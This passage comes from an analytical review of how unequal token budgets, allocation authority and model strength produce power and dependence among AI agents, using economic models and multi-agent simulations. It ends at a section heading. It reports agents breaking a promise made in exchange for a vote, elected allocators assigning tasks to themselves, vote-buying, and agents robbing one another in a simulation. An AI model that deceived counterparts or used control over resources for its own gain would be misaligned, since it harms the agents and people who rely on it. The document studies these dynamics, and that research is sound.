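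Another go-between would bring the price down again, as in the experiments with rings, but only if it has tokens to spare. When every agent has a cap, a network may contain several routes but only one agent along them with the spare capacity to pass anything on. Spare capacity therefore matters more than the number of links. A's power also depends on its own cap. If A has too few tokens to pass on even one message, it has nothing to sell, but if it can serve only one of several pairs, they have to outbid each other.

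B and C must also have interests that A doesn't share and something to offer that A wants. Agents that work for competing companies or earn separate rewards would be more likely to bargain over access than agents that share one goal.

An experiment could test this account by giving agents separate rewards and lowering their token cap in small steps. The amount A receives for acting as go-between should stay low while the others have enough tokens for a direct link, then jump once they don't. If it jumped at the same point even when a second go-between had plenty of spare tokens, the lack of alternatives could not fully explain the increase.

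## How do unequal budgets make some agents depend on others?

An agent that has tokens others lack can gain power without being a go-between. Economists have long asked how people with the same abilities and preferences end up as employers and employees. Their models combine unequal wealth with an upfront cost of starting work. AI agents may face both conditions, but they differ from people in ways that affect who becomes dependent.

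### Roemer's corn economy

In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class*, Roemer (1982) imagines a society that produces only corn. Everyone needs one bushel a week. The slow way to grow it takes six days of work and no seed. The fast way takes three days, including the time to replace the seed it uses. There is enough seed for half the people to grow their corn the fast way, but a few people own all of it.

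The owners have more seed than they can work themselves, so they offer others a bushel a week to work it. If they asked for only five days' work, everyone using the slow method would want a job. There is too little seed to employ them all, so competition for jobs pushes the working week up to six days. In that time, a worker grows two bushels with the fast method and keeps one, and the owner keeps the other. This happens without anyone cheating or threatening anyone else. If everyone had an equal share of the seed, each person would need to work only four and a half days. If seed were abundant, owners would have to compete for workers, and the working week would fall to three days.

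Roemer proves that people who have the same needs and want to work as little as possible sort themselves into five classes by wealth. The corn example shows why. A day of hired work on the seed produces a third of a bushel. The owner pays half of that in wages and keeps the other half, which equals a day's wage. A person can therefore work one day less for each day of work their seed can occupy.

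| Days of work the seed can occupy | Days the person works | How the person makes a living |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | works only for others |
| 1 | 5 | 1 day on own seed, 4 days for others |
| 3 | 3 | works only on own seed |
| 4 | 2 | works on own seed and hires someone for 2 days |
| 6 | 0 | only hires others |

The same classes arise if people can lend to each other but not hire each other. A borrower works six days, grows two bushels and gives one to the lender, which leaves both as well off as if the lender had hired the borrower. If this holds for AI agents, forbidding them to hire each other would change little as long as those with spare tokens could lend them and demand a lot in return. Roemer points out that the equivalence is a logical result and that real labor and credit markets differ in ways the model leaves out.

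Roemer calls it exploitation when people work longer than they would need to if everyone had equal wealth. Critics reply that the owners may have gone hungry to save what they own, or may have skills that the workers lack. The argument about saving is weaker for AI agents because developers usually set their starting budgets.

### Start-up costs and borrowing limits

In 1986, Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal applied similar reasoning to farming. In their analysis, a household's land limits how much it can borrow, which affects whether its members farm for themselves, work for others or hire workers. Banerjee and Newman study the choice of occupation more generally in *Occupational Choice and the Process of Development* (1993). In their model, employment arises only if wealth is unequal enough. Poor people then work for wages because they can't borrow enough to start a business, while wealthy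 people become entrepreneurs and monitor workers. In a 1990 version of the paper, they show that the initial distribution of wealth can determine whether an economy ends up with widespread self-employment or with factories.

Ghatak and Jiang (2002), in *A simple model of inequality, occupational choice, and development*, reduce this mechanism to a few steps. Starting a business costs an amount *I*. Someone with wealth *a* has to borrow the rest and will owe *r*(*I* − *a*), where *r* is 1 plus the interest rate. A borrower who doesn't repay gets caught with probability *p* and then suffers a penalty worth *F*. Lenders therefore lend only to people who would lose at least as much by defaulting as they would gain, which requires

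*a* ≥ *I* − *pF*/*r*.

The poorest people need the largest loans and have the most to gain from not repaying, so no one will lend to them at any interest rate.

Each business needs one owner and one worker. If more than half the people can't start a business, there are more potential workers than jobs, and the wage falls to what a worker could earn alone. If fewer than half can't start one, owners compete for workers until the wage equals an owner's income.

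### An example with token budgets

Suppose ten equally capable agents earn tokens by completing tasks. An agent working alone on small tasks earns 10,000 tokens a day after costs. A large project pays 120,000 tokens and takes two agents one day. One of them leads it and has to put up 60,000 tokens in advance to cover reading the code and both agents' work. An agent can work on only one project a day, and no agent lends tokens. The table shows each agent's daily income under four distributions of starting budgets.

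| Starting budgets | Projects | Income of each agent able to lead | Income of each other agent | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 for everyone | 5 | 30,000 | – | 300,000 |
| 130,000 for three agents, 30,000 for seven | 3 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 220,000 |
| 50,000 for everyone | 0 | – | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 80,000 for four agents, 30,000 for six | 4 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 260,000 |

The first two groups start with 600,000 tokens in total. In the unequal one, seven agents compete for three places, so earnings from helping on a project fall to 10,000, the same as from working alone. The last two groups start with 500,000 tokens, and in this case inequality raises total income because no agent in the equal group has enough tokens to start a project. Those agents could start one by pooling their budgets if they trusted each other enough.

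In the second group, the three rich agents have 70,000 unused tokens each. If they lent 30,000 tokens to each of three poor agents, six agents could lead projects, and pay would rise to 30,000 for everyone, including the four agents that got no loan. The three rich agents would then earn 20,000 less from their own projects, so as a group they have a reason not to lend at low interest. But each could gain by making one loan at high interest, because a single extra project would not raise pay and the borrower would earn up to 40,000 more. Lenders also need to expect repayment. If a defaulting agent can expect to lose only 20,000 tokens, and loans carry no interest, agents need at least 40,000 tokens of their own to borrow, which rules out all seven poor agents.

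The poor agents get a bad deal, but they don't yet depend on any lead in Emerson's sense, because an agent that loses its place can earn just as much alone. If there were no small tasks and each agent used 5,000 tokens a day just to keep running, an agent with 30,000 tokens and no place on a project would run out in six days, so it would accept very poor terms. It would depend on the three leads together, though not on any one of them as long as they compete. If only one agent had enough tokens to start projects, all the others would depend on that agent. Unequal budgets are therefore most likely to concentrate power when poor agents have no other way to earn and very few agents have enough tokens to start a project.

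### Do these models apply to AI agents?

The idea of start-up costs applies fairly well to AI agents, since an agent often has to read a lot before it can do anything useful. But much of the spending happens during the work. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) measured a team in which one agent planned and another carried out the plan. On a set of financial questions, the planner wrote 634 tokens per task on average, while the other agent read 239,071, because it reread the growing record of its work at every step. Across five sets of tasks, carrying out the plan typically cost about six times as much as making it.

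The roles in the economic models could be reversed among AI agents. A human worker needs only time, while an employer needs capital. Among agents, doing the work uses most of the tokens, so an agent with a small budget might be able to plan the work but not do it. An agent with no tokens can't even sell its labor, since somebody has to give it tokens before it can act.

Borrowing limits probably apply to agents too. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a system of trade between agents, notes that agents would get no credit under ordinary lending because they own nothing a lender could seize, and suggests that they pledge their reputation instead. In Ghatak and Jiang's terms, a valuable reputation raises the penalty *F* and therefore the amount an agent can borrow. But a new agent has no reputation to lose, so this would help established agents most. Zhang and Shang warn of a separate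 problem, in which agents describe loans that never change anyone's balance.

It is less clear that an agent with many tokens would hire others. Roemer's owners hire because they can't work all their seed themselves, whereas an agent with spare tokens can reason for longer or, if the rules allow it, run copies of itself. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions that take several steps, either alone or as a sequence of agents. With 1,000 tokens for thinking, the single agent was right 55.1 percent of the time and the sequence 50.7 percent. With 100 tokens, the sequence led by 46.2 to 33.3 percent, but it also wrote almost four times as much visible text, so the two did not use the same amount of computation. A token-rich agent may still hire others to save time, or because they have information it lacks.

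Economic models also assume that people plan their spending sensibly. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight AI models could not accurately predict how many tokens they would use on coding tasks, although they had some ability to identify the tasks that would use many. An agent might therefore start a project without enough tokens to finish it, and need help even though it began with a large budget.

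Agents may not use the wealth they have. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a town in which 100 agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. In one experiment, they gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. Almost two weeks later, their advantage over the other agents was still 96.7 percent of the grant. They had spent only about 200 rupees more than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall.

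Agents who owned businesses also responded slowly to changes in demand. When Regmi and colleagues raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold but total wages rose only 3 percent. In the models, wages rise only if owners compete for workers, and these owners seldom changed wages or prices. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might change this, but they didn't test it. Agents in this town spent money on goods and labor, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would do with extra tokens.

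### Five models that pay for their own thinking

The Energy Society of Hansen and colleagues tests dependence more directly, because its agents stop when they no longer have enough energy to generate tokens. Each simulated day offers 12 exam questions as jobs, four of them hard. The agents first recommend an action for every member of the group. Each agent then decides for itself whether to attempt a job, give energy to another agent or do nothing, which uses 10 units of energy. Agents that solve the same job share the reward, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The agents can see each other's energy and recent actions, and they are instructed to stay active.

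The five agents run on different models, and those on larger models pay more per token. The table shows the results when each agent was instructed to maximize its own energy, averaged over five 30-day runs. The token counts are estimates, calculated by dividing each agent's spending by its price per token.

| Model | Energy per 1,000 tokens | Tokens per day | Energy spent per day | Energy earned per unit spent | Days active |
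|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30 | 4,200 | 127 | 1.39 | 30.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30 | 3,500 | 104 | 1.13 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 4,700 | 140 | 1.42 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 7,800 | 330 | 0.55 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 10,000 | 451 | 0.38 | 5.2 |

The largest model paid 1.5 times as much per token as the smallest ones and generated more than twice as many tokens, but it didn't earn enough to cover the extra cost. Across the competitive experiments, only 16 percent of its attempts were at hard jobs, compared with 58 percent for Gemma4-E4B.

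### Price or verbosity?

No agent ran out of energy when Hansen and colleagues deducted it at the same rate for every model, but that rate, 15 units per 1,000 tokens, was also lower for all of them. The lower rate seems to have mattered a great deal. At 15 units, the two larger models gained 1.74 and 1.51 units for each unit they used. If the rate had been 30 units and the models had behaved the same way, these figures would have halved to 0.87 and 0.76, so both models would have been losing energy. The three smaller models would still have gained more than they used.

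This assumes that agents would have used about as many tokens at the higher price. They probably would have, because the largest model generated roughly 10,000 tokens a day whether it paid 15 or 45 units per 1,000, and the others' use hardly changed either. The halved figures can also be checked against the original experiment, in which the smaller models paid 30 units. They earned 1.39, 1.13 and 1.42 per unit spent, close to the 1.33, 1.07 and 1.38 calculated by halving.

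The energy charge for tokens therefore seems to have determined whether any agent ran out, and which agents did depended largely on how many tokens each used. The extra charge for size worsened the larger models' shortage, but they would probably have run short of energy even if every model had been charged 30 units. This is less certain for Qwen3-8B, because its estimated figure of 0.87 is close to 1 and there were only five runs.

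### Rescue by the smaller models

In the competitive experiment, agents sometimes recommended that others give them energy, but none did. When every agent was instead instructed to maximize the group's total energy, the two larger models received 59 donations over the five runs, and no other agent received more than three. Donations increased Qwen3-8B's average active time from 14.0 to 19.2 days and Qwen3.5-9B's from 5.2 to 10.4 days. Both models still ran out of energy at least once in every run.

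In the cooperative experiment, Gemma4-E4B used 29 percent of its actions to make donations and ran out of budget in two of the five runs. Qwen3.5-4B ran out in one. Neither ran out in the competitive experiment. If donations count as spending, every agent in the cooperative experiment spent more than it earned.

Qwen3.5-9B earned only 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so the group lost about two thirds of the energy that agent received. Given their instructions, the smaller agents that donated the energy would probably have done better to leave it inactive. They may have thought that a revived agent would earn more for the group.

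When every agent paid the same low price for tokens, none ran out and none donated, even under the shared goal. Some agents still earned more than others, so the donations in the original version seem to have been rescues rather than attempts to make everyone equal.

In this society, the larger model needed help from the smaller agents because it used more energy than it earned, which reverses the usual roles in the economic models. The smaller agents could have demanded something in return, such as a promise to leave them the best jobs, but the rules provided no way to enforce a promise or collect a debt. The experiment therefore shows how agents can come to need each other's energy, but not what terms a donor could impose.

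### The cost of discussion and the effect of fewer jobs

Hansen and colleagues also ran the simulation without the daily recommendations. In the competitive version, Qwen3.5-9B's average energy use fell by half, and it stayed active for 15.6 days instead of 5.2. Qwen3-8B lasted 27.2 days and ran out of energy in only one of the five runs. But agents chose the same jobs more often and had to share the rewards. These collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run, and agents attempted fewer hard jobs. Discussion therefore helped the group coordinate but made its most talkative members more dependent on others.

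With a shared goal and no discussion, Qwen3-8B never ran out of its budget, while Qwen3.5-9B still did in every run. The smaller agents made fewer donations, but Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B each ran out in one run.

Another variant offered six jobs a day instead of 12. In the competitive version, the three small models stayed active throughout. Qwen3-8B lasted 9.2 days instead of 14.0, and Qwen3.5-9B lasted 7.2 days instead of 5.2, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Under the shared goal, both larger models were active for less time, and Gemma4-E4B ran out in three of the five runs instead of two. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never ran out and earned about 1.3 units for each unit spent.

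This is the closest the simulation comes to tightening the cap on access to tasks, but the cap may hardly have limited the agents. Six jobs were still enough for each of the five agents to have its own, although only two were hard instead of four. Having fewer jobs to consider also seems to have saved tokens, as average spending fell by 16.5 units a day in the competitive version and 18.5 in the cooperative one.

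### Would larger models usually become dependent?

The result depends heavily on the choice of models and jobs. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters, and the five came from different families, so they differed in more than size. A much stronger model could sustain longer thinking if it solved far more of the hard jobs. Rewards that rose more steeply with difficulty would also favor such a model. Hansen and colleagues ran each version only five times and warn against reading much into small differences.

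Their instructions also gave agents a reason to save energy and either to compete or to cooperate. But instructions probably don't fully explain how agents treat others in need, because the models that Masumori and Ikegami tested reacted differently to a shortage without being told to survive.

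## Does power come from holding resources or from deciding who gets them?

An agent may own almost nothing and still decide which other agents get tokens or paid work. If that gives it power, an overseer who looks only at token balances could miss the most powerful agent in a group. Researchers can test whether it does by starting all agents with the same resources and changing what one agent is allowed to decide.

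### The supplier's discretion

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) built on Emerson's theory of dependence to explain how outside suppliers influence organizations. Jaquette explains in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* that their resource dependence theory adds to Emerson's the supplier's discretion over who gets the resource. Every organization needs electricity, but an electricity company has little power over customers if it can't refuse to sell to them. Conversely, a secretary who decides who gets to see the boss may have power without owning anything that visitors want.

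In *Measuring Organizational Power*, Meier (1980) applied a similar idea to 127 US federal agencies. The Social Security Administration had plenty of money, but Congress constrained it with detailed rules. The National Institutes of Health had both money and the freedom to set its own priorities, and Meier considered it far more powerful. His measure of power therefore multiplies a score for resources by a score for autonomy. The multiplication is an assumption, and autonomy proved hard to measure. When 22 experts rated 20 agencies in the Department of Agriculture, their ratings correlated at 0.53 with his resource scores but only 0.17 with his autonomy scores.

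Research on organizations broadly supports resource dependence theory. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Nienhüser (2008) reports that university departments that bring in important outside resources receive more of the university's internal resources. *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, a meta-analysis of 147 tests, found that organizations respond to dependence by forming alliances, joint ventures and mergers. But in *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) point out that some of the original evidence came from comparing whole industries instead of companies. This evidence seemed to show competitors sharing board members, which US law had banned since 1914, because the industry categories were so broad that they grouped drug makers with paint makers.

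*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) argues that a company may do better to give people access to a critical resource than ownership of it, because ownership can weaken their incentive to specialize. For example, an AI agent with access to a company's code might have little to bargain with until it has learned how the code works, while an agent that owns tokens can offer them to others without learning anything.

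### An election with and without real authority

Zhang and Shang tested how allocation authority affects AI agents. They ran 24 worlds of the kind described earlier, each with six identical agents and three paid tasks a day. Half the worlds used GPT models and half used DeepSeek models. The agents could talk in public or in private, give each other energy, stand for office and vote. They were told to survive, but not how to treat each other.

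The main comparison uses 12 of these worlds. In six, the elected agent assigns the day's tasks. In the other six, the agents hold the same elections, but the winner is a figurehead and a program assigns the tasks at random. Each version has three GPT worlds and three DeepSeek worlds, with matched starting conditions and task schedules. Since both versions have campaigns, votes and an office, a difference between them should come from the authority to assign tasks.

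The inequality index combines the two Gini coefficients introduced earlier, for tasks received so far (*G_A*) and energy held (*G_E*), and averages them over *T* days:

D = (1/T) × Σ (0.5 × G_A(t) + 0.5 × G_E(t))

Suppose six agents have received 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 tasks and hold 0, 0, 5, 10, 20 and 25 units of energy. The coefficients are 0.09 for tasks and 0.53 for energy, so the index for that day is 0.31. Agents can thus receive nearly equal numbers of tasks while holding very unequal amounts of energy.

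The table shows how the results changed when the elected agent could assign tasks.

| Measure | GPT | DeepSeek | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality index | +0.122 | +0.047 | +0.085 |
| Gini coefficient for tasks | +0.015 | +0.025 | +0.020 |
| Gini coefficient for energy | +0.230 | +0.069 | +0.149 |
| Allocator's self-assignment | +0.434 | +0.145 | +0.290 |
| Days without assigned tasks | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
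| Longest exclusion from tasks, in days | −1.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |

Allocation authority raised inequality in both model families. Allocators gave themselves more tasks, but they also left fewer days unassigned and never excluded any agent for as long as the random program did. Zhang and Shang don't explain why a random program would leave more days unassigned than an elected agent. If this was a quirk of the program, a better one might match the allocators' reliability without the extra inequality.

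### Why did energy become more unequal than access to tasks?

Energy accounts for almost nine tenths of the rise in the index. One possible reason is that the tasks were not equally useful. The agents in these 12 worlds solved 62 tasks and earned 944 units. Since tasks paid 14, 22 or 34 units, at least 54 of the 62 must have paid 14. An allocator that kept the easy tasks for itself and gave the hard ones to others could gain more energy than they did while the number of tasks per agent stayed nearly equal.

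The other possible reason is that some agents ran out of energy sooner. If six agents hold equal amounts and one of them drops to zero, the Gini coefficient for energy rises from 0 to 0.167, slightly more than the average effect of allocation authority. Running out was common. On average, agents were active for only 11 days and made about 23 model calls a day, which used 1.9 units of energy on top of the 3 deducted daily. Zhang and Shang don't report how much of the effect came from agents running out and how much from differences among those still active.

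The agents ran short of energy because they solved only about five tasks per world, not just because the number of tasks was capped. Three tasks a day could have brought in 70 units of energy if there was one of each kind, while six active agents used about 29. Better problem-solvers might have had enough energy under the same cap, and the right to assign tasks might then have mattered less for survival.

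### Promises, votes and a broken deal

The power to assign tasks gave candidates something to offer. In the six worlds where the winner assigned tasks, agents promised access to tasks ten times and traded votes for access three times. In the six worlds where the winner was only a figurehead, they did neither. On average, the agent that won most often held office 55 percent of the time when the office had this power and 45 percent when it didn't.

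In one case, agent A5 offered A4 one of the three task slots and first choice of task category in return for its vote. A5 won, but the next assignment in the system's log gave the tasks to A2, A6 and A1. Later, A5 told A4, "I made you a promise and I broke it." A5 did not take a slot itself, so simple greed doesn't explain the broken promise. The offer of first choice fits the idea that some tasks were much more valuable than others.

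Zhang and Shang counted 54 promises of access across all 24 worlds and found that agents kept 15 and broke two. They counted a promise as broken only if the candidate won, controlled the assignment, filled every slot and withheld the promised task even though the other agent had met all the conditions. The other 37 promises counted as neither kept nor broken, for example because the candidate lost. A search for promise-like wording alone had found 169 possible promises, including requests and hypothetical offers, so overseers who audit logs would need to check messages against actions.

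The allocator also depended on the other agents, because it needed their votes to stay in office. In a few cases, an agent admitted a failure, announced its withdrawal and did not stand in the next election. This happened once in the six worlds of the main comparison where the winner had authority. It happened nine times in four further worlds that replaced political words such as "leader" with neutral symbols but kept the same allocation rights. Agents in those worlds still competed for the office, so its appeal did not depend on the political words.

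### What happens without work, or without a need for energy?

Zhang and Shang also ran one world without any paid tasks. The agents sent 83 messages and their leaders chose supplies for the group eight times, but no agent gave energy to another. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents made 86 transfers. These averaged only 1.6 units, but 34 went to agents that would otherwise have had too little energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of those agents survived it.

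The lack of transfers in the world without tasks doesn't show that agents need productive work before they start to trade. Its six agents stopped because they had used up a separate quota of model calls, and they still had energy left. More energy could not have kept them going, so they had little reason to ask for it. Two of the 12 worlds with paid tasks also had no transfers.

In the four worlds with symbolic energy, where running out had no consequences, transfers nearly disappeared but agents kept competing for tasks, as described earlier. Zhang and Shang conclude that political life shifted from keeping agents active to controlling scarce work. But the totals combine two different responses:

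| Change per world when energy became symbolic | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | −19.5 | −0.5 |
| Promises of access to tasks | 0 | +13.5 |
| Votes exchanged for access | 0 | +1.5 |
| Longest exclusion from tasks, in days | +5.0 | +2.5 |

Neither GPT nor DeepSeek agents replaced gifts of energy with promises, though there were only two worlds per family. GPT agents stopped giving energy but made no more promises than before, while DeepSeek agents made many more promises but had hardly given any energy before. Longer exclusions did occur in both families, as did a tendency to give tasks to agents that had already received more of them, which happened on half of all days.

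Part of the increase may be due to agents staying active longer. With symbolic energy, all six agents stayed active for the full 25 days, more than twice the average in the main comparison. This gave them more opportunities to make promises, and an excluded agent could stay excluded for longer. But promises rose from nine to 36 in the matched worlds, more than the extra time alone would suggest.

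The agents competed for tasks that earned them nothing they needed. They could still see their energy balances and may have treated them as a score. Emerson's theory allows for this because dependence rests on what someone wants, whether or not they need it. An allocator could therefore have power over agents whose survival is secure, as long as they still want what it hands out.

### How strong is the evidence for allocation authority?

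The main comparison isolates the effect of authority better than most experiments with societies of AI agents, but it includes only 12 worlds. Zhang and Shang had registered a threshold of p ≤ 0.025 in advance, and the result was exactly 0.025. There are 400 ways to label the worlds with three of each version in each model family, all equally likely if authority made no difference. Ten of them produce an effect of at least 0.085 in either direction, which gives the p-value of 10/400. Labelings come in mirror-image pairs with effects of equal size, so one more pair with an effect that large would have raised the p-value to 0.03, above the threshold.

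The effect stayed between 0.067 and 0.103 when the researchers left out any one of the 12 worlds, so it does not depend on a single world. But it was more than twice as large for GPT as for DeepSeek, and three worlds of each version are too few to show how much it varies within a model family. The effect might also differ for models that can solve the harder tasks.

The comparison also does not show that authority matters more than wealth. All agents started with the same energy, so the experiment did not test how much a rich agent without authority could have demanded. A direct test would give one agent extra energy and another the right to assign tasks, then measure which of them gets more votes, gifts or favors from the rest. The number of tasks per day was also the same in every world, so it is still unknown whether a tighter cap on tasks would make the allocator more powerful.

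### Who enforces the decision?

The allocators in these worlds didn't need wealth to impose their decisions, because a program enforced their assignments and agents could take only the tasks they were given. Authority is weaker without such enforcement. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, for example, agents gained authority by making proposals, but other agents could ignore those proposals.

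An older experiment shows how much can depend on such rules. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents would submit to a ruler to escape violence, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people would. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, could farm, trade, donate or rob each other. An agent being robbed could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber could take its food or land at will from then on and was expected to protect it from others.

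In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually submitted to the same ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, this took 21 days. Robbery made up more than 60 percent of actions at first and fell as agents submitted, while farming and trade increased.

However, much of this result came from the experiment's rules. The researchers told agents that submission was permanent, and the program did not let subordinates refuse a robbery by their superior. If agents can submit but never withdraw, power will tend to accumulate even if each agent submits for local reasons. The experiment therefore shows that agents used a form of authority the researchers had built, but leaves open whether they would have invented it.

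Scarcity is also a doubtful explanation for the early violence. Each agent needed only one unit of food a day and could farm five on average, since it started with ten units of land and a day's harvest was that amount times a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt, on the other hand, told agents to be self-centered and ranked glory above self-preservation.

Dai and colleagues directly varied one resource limit, the agents' memory. In the baseline, agents remembered their last 30 interactions. When they could remember only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to unite under a ruler, and the paper also mentions a failure to unite at all. Agents that forgot their defeats kept fighting until they had nothing left. A tighter memory limit delayed the concentration of power, at least in this model and with three runs per setting. Making the model's answers less random also delayed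 or prevented submission, so a single ruler was not inevitable even under these rules.

### When the allocator needs supporters with money

An allocator may need resources of its own if no program enforces its decisions. *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) models institutions that start with no wealth and gain power only when members pay them fees. An institution can use this income to defend itself, punish attacks on members and redistribute wealth. The 20 members of society can keep their capital, give it to others or use it to attack, and wealthier members have more impact. The members follow an algorithm fitted to human behavior, not a language model, and the institutions follow fixed scripts.

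In one experiment, members started with very unequal wealth and chose between two institutions. The first was designed to reduce inequality, and the second returned wealth in proportion to the fees each member had paid.

| | Reduces inequality | Returns wealth in proportion to fees |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all members who joined | 39% | 35% |
| Share of poorest class who joined | 70% | 22% |
| Share of richest class who joined | 2% | 56% |
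| Share of society's wealth it held | 3.8% | 13.9% |

The institution with more supporters held far less wealth, because its supporters were poorer. When the two institutions came into conflict, the richer one usually won, so wealth largely decided which allocator could act. In Zhang and Shang's elections, by contrast, every agent's vote counted equally, so the right to allocate did not depend on wealth.

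Enforcement also affects how much an institution needs to hold. Richards and colleagues searched for the government that would make members richest on average when everyone started with equal wealth. The best one held 1.5 percent of society's wealth if all members behaved normally, but 27 percent if a fifth of them were thieves who worked together.

Members may also support an allocator because they are worse off outside it. In another version, one of the two institutions attacked anyone who had not joined it, and 87 percent of the society joined. Once nearly everyone had joined, it had few people left to attack, and the society ended up richer than with no institutions. The strategy failed if another institution was already strong enough to defend its members. In Emerson's terms, the aggressive institution gained power by making the alternatives worse, and an established rival limited that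 power by keeping an alternative available.

The agents in this model were tuned to make choices that increase their wealth, so the model shows what self-interested agents might do under these rules. Language models might choose differently.

### Allocators that favor efficiency

An allocator can create inequality even if it keeps nothing. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a language model assigned tasks one at a time to a group of smaller models with different abilities. It could see how many tasks each had received and how well each had performed. Most of the models tested as allocators favored efficiency so strongly that they distributed tasks very unequally. Zhang and Shang's agents all had the same abilities at the start, so their allocators had less reason to favor some agents for efficiency.

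When the researchers also limited how much the allocator could write, it had less room to reason and favored efficiency even more. Simple threats or temptations in the prompt, by contrast, could push it towards fairer but less efficient choices. The output limit applied only to the allocator, yet it changed what the other models received. An agent may therefore lose access to work because the agent assigning that work is capped, even if its own budget stays the same.

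## Do agents with better models or more compute win at the others' expense?

An agent that is neither a go-between nor an allocator can still gain from others by bargaining better. Most experiments suggest that a better model helps, but there is much less evidence that giving the same model more tokens does. An agent gains at another's expense if it takes a larger share of a deal's value, but neither has to lose if it only makes the deal more valuable.

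### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented.

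The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants actually exchanged goods for only one run, which was all-Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They didn't know which run was real or how the runs differed.

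Chance decided who got which model in the mixed runs, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the model.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

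The effects on the chance of selling an item and on satisfaction are not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The price effects are large for a market with a median price of $12. One seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The price estimates are less reliable than the estimate for the number of deals, because only completed deals have a price. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the price estimates would overstate how well they bargained. Participants also didn't pay for their agents' tokens. In the Energy Society, where tokens used up the agents' energy, the larger models ran out, so a better model is worth having only if its extra earnings exceed the extra cost of running it.

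The extra deals may have come partly at the expense of people with Haiku, whose agents might otherwise have made some of them. The four runs produced 782 deals in total. If the second all-Opus run had about as many as the first, the mixed runs averaged about 205 each, so the weaker agents didn't reduce the total number of deals.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its chance of selling or to what it paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for those higher asking prices, the gap shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

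### Did people notice that they had the weaker model?

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

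This difference could easily be due to chance, but the group was too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer it for the result to be significant. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that people with Haiku felt cheated. In Emerson's theory, a weaker party can restore the balance by finding other partners, but people who don't notice a disadvantage have no reason to look for new ones.

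### Larger models and better prices

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They negotiated only the price, so every dollar one side gained came from the other.

The researchers tested the effect of size using six versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators in the main experiment. Because the six versions belong to one family, size is a more likely explanation for the differences here than in the Energy Society.

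Zhu and colleagues also estimated what a weaker model costs its user, using deals between two DeepSeek-R1 agents as the baseline. Three weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received 7 to 14 percent less when selling to it. A seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price. If the wholesale cost is 80 percent of the original price, a 14 percent lower price reduces the profit by 70 percent. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations in which every pair of models reached a deal, so it leaves out the cost of failed deals.

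Buyers with more money bargained worse. The average discount tended to shrink as budgets grew, with a gap of almost 9 percentage points between the two ends of the budget range. Buyers with large budgets often accepted the first price they could afford, and some revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price. A larger budget can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position if the agent treats it as a spending target.

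By contrast, *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with human negotiators and found that negotiating ability did not improve with better models. It mainly measured when agents make concessions and how rigidly they hold to their offers, so the result doesn't directly contradict findings about prices.

### Do better models create value or take it?

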